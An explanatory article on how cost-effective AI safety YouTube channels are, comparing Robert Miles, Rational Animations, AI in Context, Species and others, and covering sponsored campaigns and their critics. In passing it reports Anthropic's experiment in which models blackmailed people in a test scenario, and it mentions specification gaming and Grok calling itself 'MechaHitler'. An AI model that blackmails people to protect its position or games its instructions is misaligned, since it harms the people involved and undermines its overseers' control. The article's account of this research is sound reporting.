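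Trazzi also argued that people think of Miles first because he was first. He said that for about eight years Miles was basically the only person making videos of himself talking about AI safety, so asking about "AI safety YouTubers" almost meant asking about Miles. Miles told Shapira that when he started, academic computer science wasn't really discussing the subject, and he was naively pointing at something huge that nobody was talking about. Safety groups took up social video much later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that advocates were approaching established science creators, including the hosts of Veritasium.

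Miles's early start makes the poll weaker evidence that he explains things better than other people do, since someone who follows ten channels may name the one they found first. But it strengthens the case that he changed people's careers, because for years a student who missed his videos might not have come across any others on the subject.

Abramovitch replied that people did name other channels, just not first. He also defended the score of 12 without relying on the poll. Many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, whose audience he described as largely young, scientifically minded and fond of academic puzzles, and these are the people who might go into technical research. As a rough check, he pointed out that the average American earns about seven times the world average, so 12 for a technical audience isn't absurd. Advertisers also seem to value such viewers highly, since the trading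 firm Jane Street pays to appear on mathematics channels with fairly small audiences. Abramovitch said that he and Chen had wanted to score Miles higher but had toned it down.

This is a better argument than the poll, but it relies on an impression of who watches Computerphile. Abramovitch gave no figures for the age, country or occupation of Miles's viewers. YouTube shows creators some of this data, so Miles could probably check part of it. Anyone who finds 12 too generous can use 4, the audience score Rational Animations received, which would divide every result in the table by three.

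Miles has a fidelity score of 1 because Abramovitch defined the scale that way, so the score isn't a finding. A reader of *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* suggested using Anthropic's videos as the standard, because Miles is at the top end of the range and a company's videos are closer to what would exist without any donations. But that would multiply every channel's score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged. The gap between channels is what matters. Abramovitch gave the others half of Miles's score or less, based on one person's opinion after a couple of weeks of watching.

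### Did the videos change anyone's mind or career?

The three careers are the most direct evidence that the videos had any lasting effect. If they were the only ones in ten years, each would have cost about $330,000 on the higher estimate. The true number of careers is almost certainly larger, because Abramovitch found three without looking very hard. Drew Spartz, who runs another AI safety channel, wrote that a large chunk of people in the field say they got into it through Miles. Pour credits him with educating thousands, including many who now work on research, policy or advocacy. These are impressions from people who know the field well, and nobody seems to have done a count.

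A survey of people who work in AI safety could estimate how many of them the videos influenced. It would be much more reliable than asking around at parties, especially if it let people name several influences and didn't prompt them with Miles's name. But it would still depend on memory, and it couldn't show what proportion of viewers act on the videos, because it would leave out those who never entered the field. It also couldn't show what people would have done without the videos. A computer science student who enjoys hours of AI videos might have found the subject some other way, as Miles did by reading Yudkowsky.

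A grant for the videos shows that someone who had seen other applications thought they were worth funding. But funders belong to the same social circles as the people Abramovitch polled and have probably heard the same stories, so their support isn't independent evidence of what viewers did.

Web traffic would be more useful. Miles's 2025 video of career advice links to the advising service of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit. Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours say whether its traffic rose after the video came out. A sharp rise in the following days would be good evidence that the video caused it, because few other things would cause a rise at that time. But traffic only measures clicks, and most people who click on a careers page don't change careers.

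Changes of opinion are easier to study. The Existential Risk Observatory, a public-awareness organisation, surveys people before and after they see an article or video and counts how many change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. Its founder reported an average lasting conversion rate of 22%, mostly from work with traditional media, although the group has also tested some YouTube videos. Surveying the same people twice can reveal changes that view counts would miss. But people may also give the answer they think the researchers want, particularly when asked the same question again. A comparison group that saw something unrelated would help distinguish this effect from a real change of opinion.

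The founder also estimated that the group had persuaded about 1.8 million people in total. At 22%, that implies an audience of roughly eight million, a figure that comes mostly from newspaper circulation and that the founder thought might be a little high. Newspaper readers may skip an article that survey participants have agreed to read. Miles's viewers also differ from survey participants because they chose to watch, and many may already have been partly persuaded, so the 22% shouldn't be applied to them. Asking people who had never seen his videos the same questions before and after watching would measure how many the videos persuade.

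## Other channels and the growth of video outreach

By 2026 people who wanted to watch something about AI safety had several alternatives to Miles, some with much bigger audiences than his.

Rational Animations makes animated stories, usually about 12 minutes long. One starts with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it, and goes on to AI systems that pass tests in a similar way. According to its own description in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), the channel is a remote team of about 40 people. It had spent about $4.4 million by September 2025, more than all the other channels in Abramovitch and Chen's comparison combined.

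Rational Animations had 351,000 subscribers in April 2025 and 470,000 in August 2026, when OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* counted 34.2 million views. Some viewers came for other topics. The most popular video, with 5.5 million views, is about Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and only 16 of the 48 videos that OutlierKit sorted by topic were about AI safety.

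80,000 Hours launched AI in Context in July 2025 to "inform, entertain, and energize" people about the risks of advanced AI (Messinger and Floyd, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*). Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents it. The first major video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatises AI 2027, a forecast in story form of how superhuman AI might arrive. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 8.9 million by December 2025 (Messinger, 2025, *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*) and later passed 10 million. The team first estimated its cost at about $126,000 and later at about $160,000, most of it staff time. A second video, about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost about $174,000 and had 2.7 million views by December 2025.

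Drew Spartz's channel, Species, makes mini-documentaries. They average 18 minutes and tend to focus on worst cases, according to Social Discovery's *Species*. The channel had more than 300,000 subscribers in April 2026. Spartz estimated that it had cost $200,000 in total up to September 2025, half of it for a year of his own time. Siliconversations, which explains AI risk with stick figures, was still fairly obscure in 2025 but had an unusual success that year in getting viewers to act.

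### Why the rankings disagree

Michaël Trazzi, who objected to Miles's audience score, also posts short clips on TikTok. The table compares them with AI in Context and Miles.

| | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 160 |
| AI in Context, first video | 56 | 525 |
| AI in Context, second video | 16 | 144 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 46 |

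The AI in Context figures are for December 2025 and the others for about September. Miles's row uses the $1 million cost and leaves out Computerphile.

The clips are far ahead on views, but the first AI in Context video produced more than three times as many minutes per dollar. The cost of the clips is also understated, because Trazzi cuts most of them from other people's interviews and the figure leaves out the cost of making those interviews.

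After adjusting for quality, Abramovitch found that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than short clips or long podcasts. He called this a very weak claim because he had so few channels to compare. The result also depends on his quality scores. He gave the TikTok clips an overall quality of 0.1, which reduces their 160 minutes per dollar to 16. Trazzi, after going through his ten most popular clips, gave them a 1.

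Advertising prices help somewhat here, because advertisers care whether a video influences anyone. Spartz said that ads on long YouTube videos bring in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views, and that views of short videos are worth 10 to 100 times less. Part of the gap is due to long videos having room for more ads. The gap in new followers is smaller. About 0.8% of views of Trazzi's most popular clip led to a new follower, compared with 2.2% for the first AI in Context video. The average for Trazzi's clips is probably lower, since this was his best one.

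The table looks unfavorable to Miles, whose high ranking depended on an audience score of 12. The first AI in Context video would need a quality score of just over 1 to match his adjusted result of 557, and about 3.3 to match his higher result, which includes Computerphile. But this compares one very popular video with ten years of work, and the second AI in Context video, on a similar budget, produced only about a quarter as many minutes per dollar.

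Nobody knows how valuable those minutes are. Messinger suggested that an hour of watching could be between a third and a three-hundredth as valuable as an hour reading the 80,000 Hours website. The first video cost 11 cents per hour watched, so by that estimate the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33.

### Getting viewers to act

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argued that if the aim is to get people to act, evaluators should count actions. His main example was a May 2025 Siliconversations video, *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick was to email an elected representative using a tool made by ControlAI, a British nonprofit. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

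ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views. Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it had produced many fewer emails. If so, it produced emails at a rate below 0.14% of views, less than a seventeenth of the rate for the Siliconversations video. Trazzi attributes the difference to Siliconversations spending the whole video asking people to send the email, whereas most channels talk about AI risk in general and put a link underneath. This seems plausible, although regular viewers of a small channel may also be more willing to do what its creator asks. Sending an email is a very small step, and Trazzi gave no evidence about how the representatives responded.

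Trazzi's proposed formula multiplies views by the number of successful calls to action per view. This would be unfair to explainers with no call to action, which score zero however well they teach. He recognised that the formula was short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. He described his own introduction to AI 2027 as a podcast interview, then the full text, then the Species video about it, then the AI in Context video, so it would be hard to say which deserved the credit.

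Trazzi therefore preferred to compare only channels with the same purpose, and to look for the stage at which the most people drop out. Introducing people to the subject, persuading them to act and recruiting them into the field need different measures. For an introduction, an evaluator could ask how many viewers were new to the subject and what they could explain afterwards. Emails are a reasonable measure of a political appeal. Recruitment takes longer, so the evaluator would have to follow people for years.

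AI in Context hadn't settled on a goal by the end of 2025. Its team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what. When a reader asked what the team was evaluating for, Messinger replied that it had no final measure of impact yet and called this its biggest open question.

### From explainers to campaigns

For about a decade, donors worried about existential risk mostly tried to persuade elite institutions. Since 2025 they have put more effort into reaching the public, often by paying creators who already have an audience.

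Mox, a San Francisco venue, announced a plan in 2025 to pay 20 video creators for three months of full-time work. In its pitch, Mox cited Miles as a model and credited him with "dozens of career changes". That may be right, but Abramovitch had asked and found only three. About a dozen creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about novels, took part in the eight-week Frame Fellowship, which finished in the spring of 2026. They had to devote 60% of their output in that period to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

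The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, started a digital media accelerator in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. ControlAI pays for collaborations with established channels, which can draw far more viewers than its own. The videos on its YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode of the science series SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

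These campaigns need a different style from Miles's. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, told the Frame fellows that words like "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to ordinary people, whereas Miles devotes a whole video to the term. His style suits someone who may go on to read the paper, but it would work poorly for a voter who has only two minutes.

Trying to reach more people can also make a video's title less accurate. Spartz told the fellows about a Species video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. But the whole scenario was fictional, and nobody died. Far more people see a title than click on it, and most of them will never hear about the conditions of the test. The Chinese article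 *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI", Huxiu, 2026) criticizes headlines and short videos for repeating the 96% blackmail rate from Anthropic's research without mentioning that the researchers had deliberately closed off every acceptable alternative.

Careful channels face the same temptation. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how the channel makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after release. The team found that lurid wording doesn't necessarily do better, so titles like the "murder" one may not reliably draw viewers. That title also wasn't a controlled test, since the video might have taken off later anyway.

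### The critics

The most serious complaint about sponsorship is that viewers can't tell whose message they are hearing. In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a popular YouTube channel, described an offer from a lobbying firm that wanted her to say AI would destroy humanity. The firm wouldn't name its client. According to Huxiu, the firm had already written the script, chosen the papers to cite, and decided how frightened she should look. Hossenfelder refused. There is no evidence that ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute was behind the offer.

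Huxiu reports that Build American AI, a group opposed to strict regulation, also paid creators $5,000 a post to express optimism about AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X have probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favour the AI industry, some of which attack "AI doomers". Few of the posts disclosed any payment.

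Hank Green, a well-known science creator who made a sponsored post with ControlAI, responded that he wants his viewers to hear a range of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his channel, including some with critics of AI companies' hype, and said he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". That is a decent defence of Green, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the sponsored video. Miles also takes grants from people who worry about AI, but an open grant for a channel's general work gives a funder much less control than a finished script does.

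Some critics think warnings about AI risk help AI companies. The blog fromjason.xyz criticises Green's videos for repeating claims that it sees as part of a strategy to have regulators shut out open-source competitors. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies themselves are the greater threat, especially to the environment.

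This is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI. A ban would end the leading companies' most ambitious work. The criticism is stronger on funding, because Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's biggest donors, were also early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners are trying to help the companies. But he concedes that many may be too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

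Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, says that this kind of alarm terrorises the public, and describes many messages from anxious readers. She wants more attention for harms that are already happening, such as pollution from data centres, fake nude images and disinformation. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, makes a similar point about government. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money has polarised the field, so policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

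Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, says there is a "massive awareness gap" for creators to fill. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, partly supports him. It found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships, so the videos don't seem to have distracted people from present harms. The campaigns also use those harms, and the Future of Life Institute's $8 million advertising campaign included mothers talking about a child's suicide. But Hickok's concern is what policymakers have time for, which this evidence doesn't address.

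### What experts said later in 2026

In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. They thought these claims overestimated existing technology and underestimated the complexity of the real world.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then issued their own warnings, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected. Evan Hubinger, first author on the mesa-optimization paper that Miles explained, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*.

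These statements come from a handful of volunteers, so they don't prove that most experts have changed their minds. Someone could also think there is a 10% risk over ten years without thinking that current systems are about to kill anyone. But a newcomer who read only the April article could easily and wrongly conclude that the best-informed people dismiss the whole idea.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects to treating the people who build AI as the authorities on its dangers. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists have hardly examined where the claims come from. Training language models doesn't make people experts on how governments or economies would respond to the models, but it does give them a better idea than most of whether the current methods for controlling AI work.

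### Which channel for whom

For a policymaker, the best choice is probably AI in Context's third video, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The video includes interviews with Soares, who co-wrote the book; Bill Foster, a sitting member of Congress; and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The presenters also explain where they disagree with the book. The MechaHitler video is a good alternative for someone who distrusts forecasts, because it is about something that happened.

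Miles's videos are the better starting point for a programmer. Rational Animations is a good supplement because it has also covered technical research on subjects such as specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but doesn't do what was intended.

A casual viewer will probably enjoy Rational Animations more, and the video about the horse needs no background. AI in Context's first video is more gripping, but it dramatises a single forecast, and one critic complained that it doesn't really make an argument. Species is less suitable as a first introduction because it emphasises worst cases. The Siliconversations video about emailing representatives best suits people who are already convinced and want something to do.
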